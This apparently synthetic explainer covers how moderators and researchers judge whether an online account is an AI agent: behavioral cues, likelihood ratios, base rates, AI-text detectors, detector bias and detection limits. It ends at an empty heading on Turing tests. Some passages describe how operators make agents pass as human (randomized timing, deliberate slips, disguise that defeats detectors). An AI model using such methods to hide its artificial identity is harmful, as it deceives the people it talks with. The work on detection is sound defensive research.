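# Surface artifacts and behavioral inconsistency as evidence that an agent is artificial

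## What counts as evidence that an agent is artificial

An artificial agent is a program that converses or acts through an online account, whether or not it is disclosed as a program. Most now run on a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Moderators, survey firms and ordinary users often need to know whether they are dealing with an artificial agent, but they cannot see who or what is operating the account, so they rely on clues. Researchers have measured how well many of these clues work, and the results depend heavily on what the clue is supposed to show and how common artificial agents are in the setting where it is used.

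In a hypothetical case, a moderator on a home-repair forum is reviewing an account, marlow72, that other members have reported as a bot. The profile describes a 72-year-old retired electrician in Bristol. The moderator can read all the account's posts and see when each went up, to the minute. The account is four months old and posts about forty times a day, sometimes at four in the morning. The replies are polite, long and free of typos. marlow72 mentioned two daughters in March but claimed in May never to have had children. One brand of heat pump comes up more often than seems natural. When the moderator sends a private question about wiring rules in the 1980s, marlow72 replies with four good paragraphs within ten seconds.

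### Marks in the text and patterns of conduct

One kind of evidence is a surface artifact, a mark in the content itself, such as word choice, punctuation, typos or word statistics. The length and polish of marlow72's replies are surface artifacts, and a moderator could judge them from one screenshot. AI-text detectors, which judge whether a language model wrote a text, also use surface artifacts. People seem to start with them too. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants tried to tell AI-generated group discussions from human ones, then named the cues that had helped them. Of their responses, 82.5% mentioned at least one feature of style, though this figure doesn't measure how reliable those cues are.

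A behavioral cue is evidence from how an agent acts over time, which covers its timing, goals, account history and consistency. The posts at four in the morning, the ten-second answer, the heat pumps and the vanishing daughters are all behavioral cues, and a screenshot of one post would show almost none of them.

The border between textual and behavioral evidence is less firm than the definitions suggest. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put undisclosed AI agents into ten-minute group chats and built a profile of each participant. The profiles included the rate of function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), the variety of the vocabulary and the emotional tone, measured across everything the participant typed. Yan and colleagues call these profiles behavioral. Most of the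 numbers in them come from text, but no single message contains them, and they describe a habit more than a surface artifact. In their data, a low rate of function words pointed to an AI agent, but a five-word message is too short to show that rate. When a researcher reports that behavior was better evidence than text, or the reverse, the result therefore depends on which measures were counted as each.

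### Three kinds of inconsistency

Inconsistency needs more care than the other behavioral cues because people use the word for three different things. The first is contradictory claims about oneself, such as those about the daughters. The second is a set of abilities that doesn't fit the claimed person. This would apply if marlow72 also explained Brazilian tax law in fluent Portuguese, or couldn't spot a fault in a photograph that would be obvious to any electrician. The third is behavior that varies less than a human's, such as always leaving the same gap between posts or never softening an opinion, whoever is arguing.

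Too much self-contradiction or too little variation may suggest that an agent is artificial, and *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) recommends looking for both. Olejnik had four small language models reply to 180 Reddit debate threads under eight prompts, each telling the model to play a human persona, such as an aggressive, sarcastic far-right commenter. One of the four models then scored how well each reply, including its own, kept to the persona's ideology. The scores varied little across topics, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the mean for a typical persona. Olejnik concludes that "excessive consistency" could help identify such accounts. Olejnik also advises investigators to check whether a suspected account remembers biographical details across threads, which tests for too little consistency, and cites Kovač and colleagues, who found that most models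 were less stable than humans in the values they expressed.

These findings need not conflict, since a program may hold a political line perfectly and still contradict itself about how many daughters it claims to have. But a moderator who treats both contradictions and their absence as signs of a machine can label anyone artificial. A human baseline, fixed in advance, guards against this. Olejnik's experiment has no such baseline because it scored no human debaters, so it cannot establish whether a committed partisan would have varied more than the models did.

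### Author, operator, deceiver

Suppose the moderator becomes sure that a language model wrote marlow72's replies. Marlow may still be a real person with arthritis who dictates two lines at a time and has a chatbot turn them into paragraphs. Who wrote the text, who operates the account, and whether the account deceives anyone are separate questions. A person may paste in AI text, as some paid survey respondents do, and a program may publish a post that somebody wrote last week. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed out in 2018 that bots often carry the speech of real people and that some accounts are "centaurs", teams of a human and a machine. A paid human who types every word under a false name deceives people without using AI.

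Lawmakers and platforms define bots differently. California's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) defines a bot as an automated account where "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" do not come from a person. The law allows bots but prohibits using one with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content and thereby encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable.

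The European Union's AI Act draws further distinctions, as the European Commission's *Article 50* page sets out. Companies that provide AI systems must ensure that people know when they are interacting with one, unless it is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text to show that AI produced it. Those who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

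Reddit cares mostly about whether a human operates an account. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that, under a policy announced in March 2026, accounts that show signs of automation may have to prove that a human is behind them, while people can still post AI-written text. Posting speed is one of the triggers. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes Reddit conceding that proof by passkey (a login that a user confirms on their own device) shows only that "a human probably did something".

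Reddit would therefore allow Marlow to use a chatbot to write posts because of arthritis, but a program selling heat pumps under Marlow's name could break California law. Word statistics are evidence of whether a person or a program wrote the text. Timing and account history are evidence of which one operates the account, though imperfect evidence. EFF warned that checks on keystrokes or mouse movements could mislabel people who use speech-to-text. To judge deception, a moderator has to look at the account's claims and apparent purpose, and even a perfect detector of AI text would not help much with either.

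### What one cue is worth

A cue's true positive rate is the share of artificial agents that show it, and its false positive rate is the share of humans who show it. Neither means much alone, since a cue that everybody shows has a true positive rate of 100%. Dividing the true positive rate by the false positive rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the cue appears among artificial agents as among humans. A cue with a ratio of 1 is worthless as evidence. Doctors weigh diagnostic tests in the same way, and *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, points out that the ratio does not depend on how common the disease is.

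The moderator, however, wants to know the chance that this particular account is artificial. That depends on the base rate, which is the share of artificial agents among all those the moderator is judging. Suppose a text test flags 90% of artificial accounts and 5% of human ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 18. The moderator runs it on 10,000 accounts on a quiet forum where 1% are artificial, then on 10,000 accounts on a forum where 30% are.

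| | 1% artificial | 30% artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial accounts | 100 | 3,000 |
| Artificial accounts flagged | 90 | 2,700 |
| Human accounts | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Human accounts wrongly flagged | 495 | 350 |
| Chance that a flagged account is artificial | 15% | 89% |

On the quiet forum, more than five out of six flagged accounts belong to people, even though the test is just as accurate there as on the other forum. The calculation is quicker with odds. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 18 gives 18 to 99, or about a 15% chance that a flagged account is artificial.

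Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which computer security has struggled with for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that an intrusion detection system needs a low false alarm rate as well as a high true positive rate. According to the review, the field still had no clear idea two decades later of how low the false alarm rate needs to be.

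In practice, the moderator seldom knows the base rate. Researchers seldom know it either, and some have assumed the number they set out to estimate. Many researchers have looked for social bots on Twitter (accounts run wholly or partly by software) with a program called Botometer, which presents one of its scores as the probability that an account is a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) explain in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* that this score assumes 15% of accounts are bots. They call using it to estimate the share of bots "a textbook example of circular reasoning".

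Many tests, including Botometer, give a score and let the user choose the threshold for flagging a case as artificial. A higher threshold wrongly flags fewer humans but misses more programs. AUC summarizes a test's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the test scores a random artificial case above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1, though in theory no test can reach 1 from text alone once models write enough like people. AUC is useful for comparing tests, but relying on it to decide whether to use one is risky because it leaves out the base rate, the share of cases that are artificial. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) ran Botometer on 4,134 accounts, about 40% of them bots, and then resampled the data so that bots made up 15%. The AUC stayed at 0.85,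 but a measure that accounts for how many flagged accounts are bots fell from 0.77 to 0.50.

For human judges researchers often use d′ (d-prime) instead, because people differ in how ready they are to cry "bot". It measures how well a judge separates two classes, whatever the judge's bias, and 0 is guessing. In the form that Yan and colleagues use, leaving aside a small correction for extreme values,

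d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

where z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A suspicious judge who catches 84% of artificial agents but also accuses 50% of humans has a d′ of 1. A trusting judge who catches 50% and accuses 16% has a d′ of 1 as well. The two are equally good at telling machines from people, but an accusation from the trusting judge is worth more: its likelihood ratio is about 3.1, against 1.7 for the suspicious one.

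### Combining cues

Back on the quiet forum, the text test has flagged marlow72, and the chance that the account is artificial stands at 15%. The account also posts around the clock. Say that 60% of artificial accounts do this and 10% of human ones (shift workers, insomniacs, couples who share a login), a likelihood ratio of 6. The rule for combining cues is to multiply:

odds after = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio

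Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by 18 and then by 6 gives 108 to 99, or a 52% chance that marlow72 is artificial. On the forum where 30% of accounts are artificial, the same two cues give a 98% chance. A missing cue is also evidence. If marlow72 had kept ordinary hours, the second ratio would have been 40% over 90%, and the chance on the quiet forum would have dropped to about 7%.

The multiplication assumes that the cues are conditionally independent. Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate this with a woman named Carol, who is more often home after six, and her dog, which barks mostly when she is out. Barking and the time of day are related, but once we know whether Carol is home, knowing the time doesn't help predict whether the dog is barking. The two can therefore count as separate evidence of whether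 she is home. The chance that she is home is initially 40%, 60% if it is past six, 60% if the dog is quiet, and 77% if both are true.

Text flags and round-the-clock posting can be correlated across the whole forum without causing a problem, since artificial accounts tend to show both. Multiplying the two cues gives the wrong answer when they are also correlated among the humans. Suppose the people whom the text test wrongly flags often polish their posts with AI and queue them in a scheduling tool, so that 40% of them post around the clock instead of 10%. On the quiet forum, the two cues would then pick out 54 artificial accounts and 198 people, where the moderator who multiplied expected 54 and about 50. The chance that an account with both cues is artificial would be 21%, not 52%. The clearest example of this error is treating the results of two AI-text detectors on the same post as independent,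 because both are likely to wrongly flag the same human prose.

A likelihood ratio can also go out of date. The true positive rate falls when models improve and stop leaving the mark, or when operators adapt. Yan and colleagues, for example, prompted their agents to make occasional slips and randomized the timing of the agents' messages. The false positive rate rises when humans begin to resemble machines. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, seems to expect this, since Engadget quotes him as saying that "using AI to write is part of how people will communicate".

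## AI-text detectors from 2023 to 2026

An AI-text detector needs only text, so the moderator reviewing marlow72 could paste in one long reply and get a verdict in seconds, without checking timestamps or account history. In 2023 that verdict was often very weak evidence. By late 2026 the best detectors wrongly flag about one in ten thousand human-written English texts, but a detector that almost never flags human writing can still miss most text rewritten by a newly released model.

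### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among them, usually from the likelier end. A detector can run the same process over a text that already exists. At each position it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

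log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

where L is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the result is 0.69. If it gave each one a probability of 1 in 20, the result is 3.0. Models tend to write text that other models find predictable, so a low value points to a machine.

The subject matter of a text can easily mislead a detector that uses perplexity alone. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector without access to the prompt assigns a very low probability to "capybara" next to "astrophysicist", and the passage had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text.

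Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. It first measures how improbable the passage's words are under one model. It then measures how improbable the second model's predictions for the same passage are under the first, which gives a baseline for how improbable any model's continuation would be in that context. The score is the first number divided by the second, and human text usually scores higher than machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text.

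DetectGPT, a 2023 method, makes many slightly altered copies of a passage and compares their probabilities with the original's. Almost any change to a model's own output tends to make it less probable, while changes to a human's sentence can raise or lower the probability. Fast-DetectGPT uses the same principle but replaces the altered copies with a calculation that needs less computing.

These methods need no examples of AI text to learn from, and early results were good. Hans and colleagues reported that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The methods have done much worse on other material. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and two other public detectors on scientific abstracts that language models had rewritten.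 With thresholds set to flag 1% of human abstracts, all four missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. Accuracy also depends on the choice of scoring models. In a test on Kazakh, Binoculars had an AUC of 0.93 with one pair of models and 0.51, about the level of chance, with another.

### Training a classifier on pairs

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, models that learn to tell human from AI text using labeled examples. The companies keep much of the detail private, but *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a strong open detector. Four language models rewrote, polished, summarized or expanded passages from scientific papers written before 2021, too early for a chatbot to have helped, while keeping the equations and citations. The originals and the new versions formed about 1.5 million pairs, matched in topic and roughly in length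 so that the classifier had to learn how a text was written rather than what it was about. Public datasets brought the training set to 10.3 million examples.

Li and colleagues then trained a language model to give AI passages higher scores than human ones. They needed only human text to set the threshold. For a 1% false positive rate, they chose the score that 1% of human passages exceed. A forum could set its threshold the same way, using posts its members wrote before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

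Pangram and GPTZero are the commercial classifiers researchers test most often. According to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram divides a text into segments, gives each a probability of being AI-written, and combines these into a label for the whole. GPTZero labels a text as human, mixed or AI, with a level of confidence. On the unaltered texts of RAID, a public benchmark, GPTZero caught 96% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 99% for MELD and 70% for Binoculars.

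A classifier can do well on a benchmark by learning quirks of how that benchmark was assembled. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 measurable features, such as vocabulary size and repeated phrases. The classifiers scored 0.97 out of 1 on one benchmark, whose human texts came largely from fiction, but did much worse when the subject matter or the generating model changed. The most important features also differed markedly between that benchmark and a second one made up of Wikipedia, Reddit and other everyday prose. High scores on a familiar benchmark are therefore poor evidence of how a detector will do on other text, such as posts on a home-repair forum.

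### Asking a frontier model

Someone with no detector can paste the text into a chatbot and ask whether AI wrote it. The literary magazine Granta did this in May 2026, after critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Many people mocked the magazine as naive, and the accusation did not hold up. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that this method became workable just a few months later.

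Desai and colleagues give the model a single document, without web access or samples for comparison. They ask it who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose. The model must list its observations, with quotations and reasons, and then estimate AI's share from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues count 0.5 or more as AI. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Across 61 models, the correlation between accuracy and general capability was 0.94. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models do better partly because they train on a web that already contains a great deal of machine-written text.

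Unlike Pangram, a chatbot gives reasons for its verdict that a moderator can check, but those reasons can be bad. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was written before language models existed because of a date in it. When it used this argument on human work that an AI had rewritten, its accuracy in judging the prose fell from 80% to 35%.

### Watermarks

Watermarking avoids guesswork by marking the text as the model writes it. In the best-known scheme, a secret random generator, seeded with the previous token, puts part of the vocabulary on a "green list" before each new token, and the model favors the tokens on that list. A detector with access to the secret counts the green tokens, and a higher count than chance would explain indicates that a watermarked model wrote the text. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) points out that the scheme depends on the cooperation of model providers.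 The lack of a watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text of unknown origin.

### The early failures

OpenAI released a detector for its GPT-2 model in 2019 and stated that it was 95% accurate, but later evaluations did not support that figure. In 2023 it released a new classifier for the ChatGPT era and withdrew it the same year. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, link OpenAI's withdrawals to continuing problems with accuracy and evidence of bias.

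The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues. According to Hans and colleagues, the study found that commercial detectors wrongly marked 48% to 76% of non-native speakers' essays for the TOEFL English exam as machine-generated. At those rates, a flag is very weak evidence, because even a detector that caught every AI essay would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to 2.1. These errors likely result from the predictability described above, since people writing in a second language often use more common words and simpler constructions, which give their writing low perplexity.

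It is less clear how far this bias persists. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, replied that its own false positives differed significantly only on texts under 300 words. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes Pangram 3.3, released in May 2026, as having fewer false positives on non-native English than its predecessors. Neither statement shows that the bias is gone from every detector still in use.

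Two papers from 2026 examine the question for other groups, though mostly with old or free detectors. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that provably predate ChatGPT and ran some of them through five popular, downloadable detectors trained on English. One is OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 2019, and another dates from 2023 and targets early ChatGPT. The worst detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only 52% of the machine ones, so its flag was weak evidence of a *human* author. Another, Fakespot, flagged 25.5% of human passages and 35% of machine ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of Fakespot's flags would be on human-written work.

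Ozaman did not test Pangram or GPTZero, neither of which lists Kazakh as a supported language. Training on Kazakh helped a great deal. Ozaman's own detector flagged 0.9% of human passages and 85% of text from the models it had trained on, a ratio of about 95, though Ozaman chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. The detector flagged only 61% of text from two models built for Kazakh.

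Autistic writers often complain that detectors and teachers mistake their writing for AI. To examine this complaint, Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general ones. It flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others, or 1.7% and 1.2% when they cut every post to 300 words. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the researchers could not confirm who was autistic or rule out that some recent posts came from AI. The result gives some support to the complaint, but because they used only one detector, it cannot show how Pangram or a prompted frontier model treats autistic writers today.

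### What a flag is worth now

The strongest results for current detectors come from Desai and colleagues, who gathered 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model that they only prompted, and Pangram 4.1, a Pangram Labs product, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. They measured false positives on 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they trusted. Gemini flagged one of these (0.01%) and Pangram flagged none. One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram Labs, which has an interest in the result, although the main finding is that general-purpose models now match the company's product.

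Dividing 97% by one in 9,687 gives Gemini's flag a likelihood ratio of about 9,400. The one-in-9,687 rate is based on a single error, so the true false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, which would lower the ratio to about 1,700. On a forum where 1% of posts are AI-written, a flagged post would have a 94% chance of being AI-written at the lower ratio and a 99% chance at the higher one. The moderator's invented test in the previous section had a ratio of 18, which gave a 15% chance.

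Others have found similarly few false positives. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 control pages from before machine text was common on the web, and the detector flagged two. False positives may be more common on recent writing. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labeled human. If people wrote all of those articles, the ratio would be nearer 190, but some may have been AI text that Pangram missed.

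These figures also depend on which label counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates for the label "AI", but much higher ones when "mixed" counted too. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its low-confidence verdicts. A moderator who accuses someone because of a "mixed" label is therefore using a considerably less reliable test than the published one.

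A correct flag doesn't show how much of the work a person did. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after an AI had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the edited ones. If Marlow does dictate to a chatbot, Pangram may well flag the posts, and the flag would be correct because a model worked on the prose.

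### New models and old detectors

A detector is trained on text from existing models, and a new model may write differently. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how this affects detection. They had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Each model condensed an abstract to a list of key points, then expanded the list into a new abstract. The researchers trained their own classifiers on different selections of these rewrites and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

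Classifiers trained on rewrites from the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of that version's rewrites. Training only on the company's earlier versions is more realistic, because it matches the situation in the weeks after a release. Classifiers trained this way still caught more than 85% of the rewrites by each of 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor in the study, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model that was the newest of the 23 versions.

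Detection held up through most releases and collapsed at two of them, rather than declining steadily over time. Those two versions also had the vocabularies farthest from their nearest predecessors'. Across all pairs of versions, the further apart two vocabularies were, the less well a classifier trained on one version caught text from the other (a rank correlation of −0.85). Someone who maintains a detector could therefore compare word frequencies in a sample from each new model to see whether the old accuracy figures are likely to hold. Classifiers trained on newer versions can also miss older text. Those trained on OpenAI's latest versions caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, and plenty of GPT-4 text is still in circulation.

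To cover every version at once, Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 classifiers side by side and flagged an abstract if any one of them fired. This caught 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' errors had been independent, they would have flagged about 21% of human abstracts. The actual rate was lower because the classifiers often flagged the same people's writing, and this kind of overlap makes it wrong to multiply two detectors' likelihood ratios. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included some of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

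Nakajima and Mizuno then tested a commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2. It wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. The share of AI rewrites it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, with no clear trend by model release date. It also missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%).

### Why both papers can be right

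Desai and colleagues found that Pangram caught 97% of AI text, while Nakajima and Mizuno found that it missed four in five of one model's rewrites. These results are compatible because the two teams tested different versions of Pangram on different tasks.

The company retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, and Desai and colleagues used 4.1. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of math-heavy scientific writing, version 3.3.2 caught 13% of AI-written proofs and version 4 caught 36%. Version 4 is a large improvement, but it still has weak spots outside ordinary prose.

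The texts also differed. The 97% applies to documents for which a model supplied both the ideas and the wording. Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrites kept the content of a human abstract, and their prompt asked for no more than 250 words, while the documents of Desai and colleagues averaged 751. In the latter study, Gemini judged the prose correctly for 96.5% of fully AI documents but only 78.6% of those where a model had written up or edited a person's ideas. Some of those edits were tiny, and the researchers did not score Pangram on this group because its makers do not count light editing as AI text.

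*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) found the same confusion throughout the field. The researchers recorded 99 people writing with AI, edit by edit, and labeled the resulting texts under several definitions of "AI-generated". Detectors often did well under one definition and poorly under others. It is still unknown how much of the gap between the two Pangram results comes from the version and how much from the task, since neither team ran version 4.1 on Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

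The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the published rates. A clean result, like any missing cue, also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of AI texts that the detector does not flag divided by the share of human texts that it does not flag. The closer this ratio is to 1, the weaker the evidence from a clean result.

| Detector and AI text | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Ratio for a flag | Ratio for a clean result |
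|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, fully AI documents (Desai and colleagues) | 97% | 0.01% | about 9,400 | 0.03 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, GPT-5 rewrites (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 93.5% | 0.02% | about 4,700 | 0.07 |
| Pangram 3.3.2, Muse-Glimmer rewrites (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 20.2% | 0.02% | about 1,000 | 0.80 |
| All 23 classifiers at once, Muse-Glimmer rewrites (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 98.6% | 11.9% | 8 | 0.02 |
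| Classifier trained on past versions, Muse-Glimmer rewrites (Nakajima and Mizuno) | 3.8% | 1% | 4 | 0.97 |
| Fakespot, Kazakh text (Ozaman) | 35% | 25.5% | 1.4 | 0.87 |

Pangram's flag remains strong evidence even for Muse-Glimmer, where the detector catches only one rewrite in five, because it so rarely flags human writing. A Muse-Glimmer rewrite is about 1,000 times as likely to be flagged as a human text. The false-positive rate is uncertain here too, because it is based on one false flag in 5,000 texts. If the true rate is 0.11%, the top of the range that Nakajima and Mizuno give, the ratio drops to about 180.

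A clean result isn't enough to clear an account, because a moderator usually doesn't know which model an operator uses. Suppose Pangram 3.3.2 labels a post human on the busier forum, where 30% of posts are AI-written. The chance that the post is AI-written falls to about 3% if the only AI in use there writes like GPT-5, but only to 25% if it writes like Muse-Glimmer. None of these rates hold for people who try to evade detection. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, fewer than 4% of AI-written abstracts remained detectable after deliberate disguise.

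### Short messages

Almost all the good results come from texts of several hundred words, but most chat messages and many posts are far shorter. As texts get shorter, detectors wrongly flag more human texts and miss more AI texts. With its standard threshold, MELD wrongly flagged 1.6% of human texts overall but 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. At a 5.5% false-positive rate, a flag's likelihood ratio could not exceed about 18 even if the detector caught every AI text. One of the classifiers that Ozaman trained wrongly flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages and 24.4% of the same kind of passage cut to 50 words. Ozaman attributes this partly to the training data, in which machine texts were shorter than human ones, so the classifier learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI.

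Zhou and Zhan tested detectors on posts about disasters, which are often only a sentence or two long. They adapted a language model to write a new post from the facts in each of 3,000 real ones. Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and several smaller language models prompted as judges had AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52, no better than guessing. At a threshold meant to keep false flags low, the best of them caught 3.6% of the AI posts.

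Training a classifier on disaster posts raised the AUC to 0.82, but much of that gain came from trivial differences. A simple classifier using seven surface features, including hashtags, web links and length, did nearly as well on the main comparison. When Zhou and Zhan evened out such features, the trained classifier's AUC on that comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. They did not test Pangram or the leading frontier models, which may do better, but a sentence that thousands of people might have typed contains little evidence for any detector to use.

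In a chat, then, a verdict on a single message is nearly useless. The natural remedy is to judge many messages together, as Yan and colleagues did with their word statistics. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether, in theory, pooling can make detection work in general.

### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that applies to any detector. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing. For any set of possible texts, the share of AI output that falls in the set may differ from the share of human writing that does. TV is the largest such difference across all sets. It is 0 if humans and AI write every text equally often and 1 if they never write the same text.

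A detector's flagged texts are one such collection, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by TV at most. Plotting the best possible true positive rate against every false positive rate, and measuring the area under that line, gives the limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, barely better than guessing, and with a TV of 0.5 it is 0.875. A detector used to accuse people must meet a stricter standard, and catching more than 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV above 0.89.

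This mathematical result is undisputed, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that total variation distance shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with experiments on artificial data and on GPT-2 models of increasing size, where the estimated distance shrank, but they acknowledged that the true distance is extremely hard to measure for real text.

The results from 2026 allow a partial check, since TV is at least the gap between a detector's true and false positive rates. For fully AI documents, the figures of Desai and colleagues imply a TV of at least about 0.97. A classifier trained on Muse-Glimmer caught 97.4% of its rewrites and flagged 1% of human abstracts, so the TV was at least 0.96 and the two were still easy to distinguish. Classifiers trained on Meta's earlier models caught only 3.8% of the rewrites because the differences they had learned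 did not carry over to Muse-Glimmer. For texts of this length, under ordinary prompts, the ceiling is still far above what most detectors achieve.

The ceiling could matter a great deal for short messages. Shortening a text can lower TV or leave it unchanged but cannot raise it, because the longer version contains everything in the shorter one.

### Many posts from one account

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reject the conclusion. They point out that anyone investigating a social media account can read many of its posts, so the relevant TV is the distance between whole collections of posts. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent posts grows. The number of posts required grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for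 a single post, so halving that distance means about four times as many posts are needed.

Suppose every reply on a forum is either "Thanks" or "Thank you". Humans choose "Thank you" 40% of the time and a program chooses it 50% of the time, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. The best possible detector has an AUC of 0.55 when judging from one reply. Counting the "Thank you"s in 100 independent replies raises the AUC to about 0.92, and 400 replies raise it above 0.99. Chakraborty and colleagues saw a similar gain with real text. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same kind of source together instead of one.

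The calculation assumes that posts are independent, as if each human post were drawn at random from everything humans write, but all the posts on a personal account come from one person. If that person learned English from textbooks and writes short, regular sentences, the trait that causes a false flag on one post will cause it on others. A hundred flagged posts may then provide no more evidence than one. Posts in the same thread are also related, because they share a topic and repeat each other's words. Posts from a machine-run account can be related too, because one persona prompt can shape all of them.

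Survey statisticians calculate the loss by treating the average score of n posts, whose scores have a correlation of r with one another, as only as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent posts. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 posts are equivalent to fewer than 5 independent posts, and adding more would never raise that number above 5.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent samples by sorting the text into clusters, such as passages on the same topic, and assuming that the clusters are independent of one another. The number of samples required rises with the size of the clusters and the strength of the dependence within them. This works well for an author who moves between subjects. But if one person's habits make the whole account a single cluster, the number of extra samples required grows with the number of posts, so collecting more may never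 be enough.

It is better to compare a suspicious account's posts with the author's own earlier writing than with human writing in general. Dycke and colleagues define a version of the detection task that makes this comparison. Someone whose regular sentences trigger a detector in 2026 may have written the same way in 2019. The account marlow72 is only four months old, so it has no such earlier posts to compare.

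## Turing tests in English and Finnish

A detector can only use what marlow72 has already posted, but a moderator can open a private chat and choose what to ask the account. Turing tests measure how well people can tell humans from programs by chatting with them. In the best-known recent test, interrogators chose a language model over a real person as the human 73% of the time. The reason they gave most often was the style of the messages. In a later test in Finnish, judging by style was less accurate than guessing.

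### One interrogator, two witnesses

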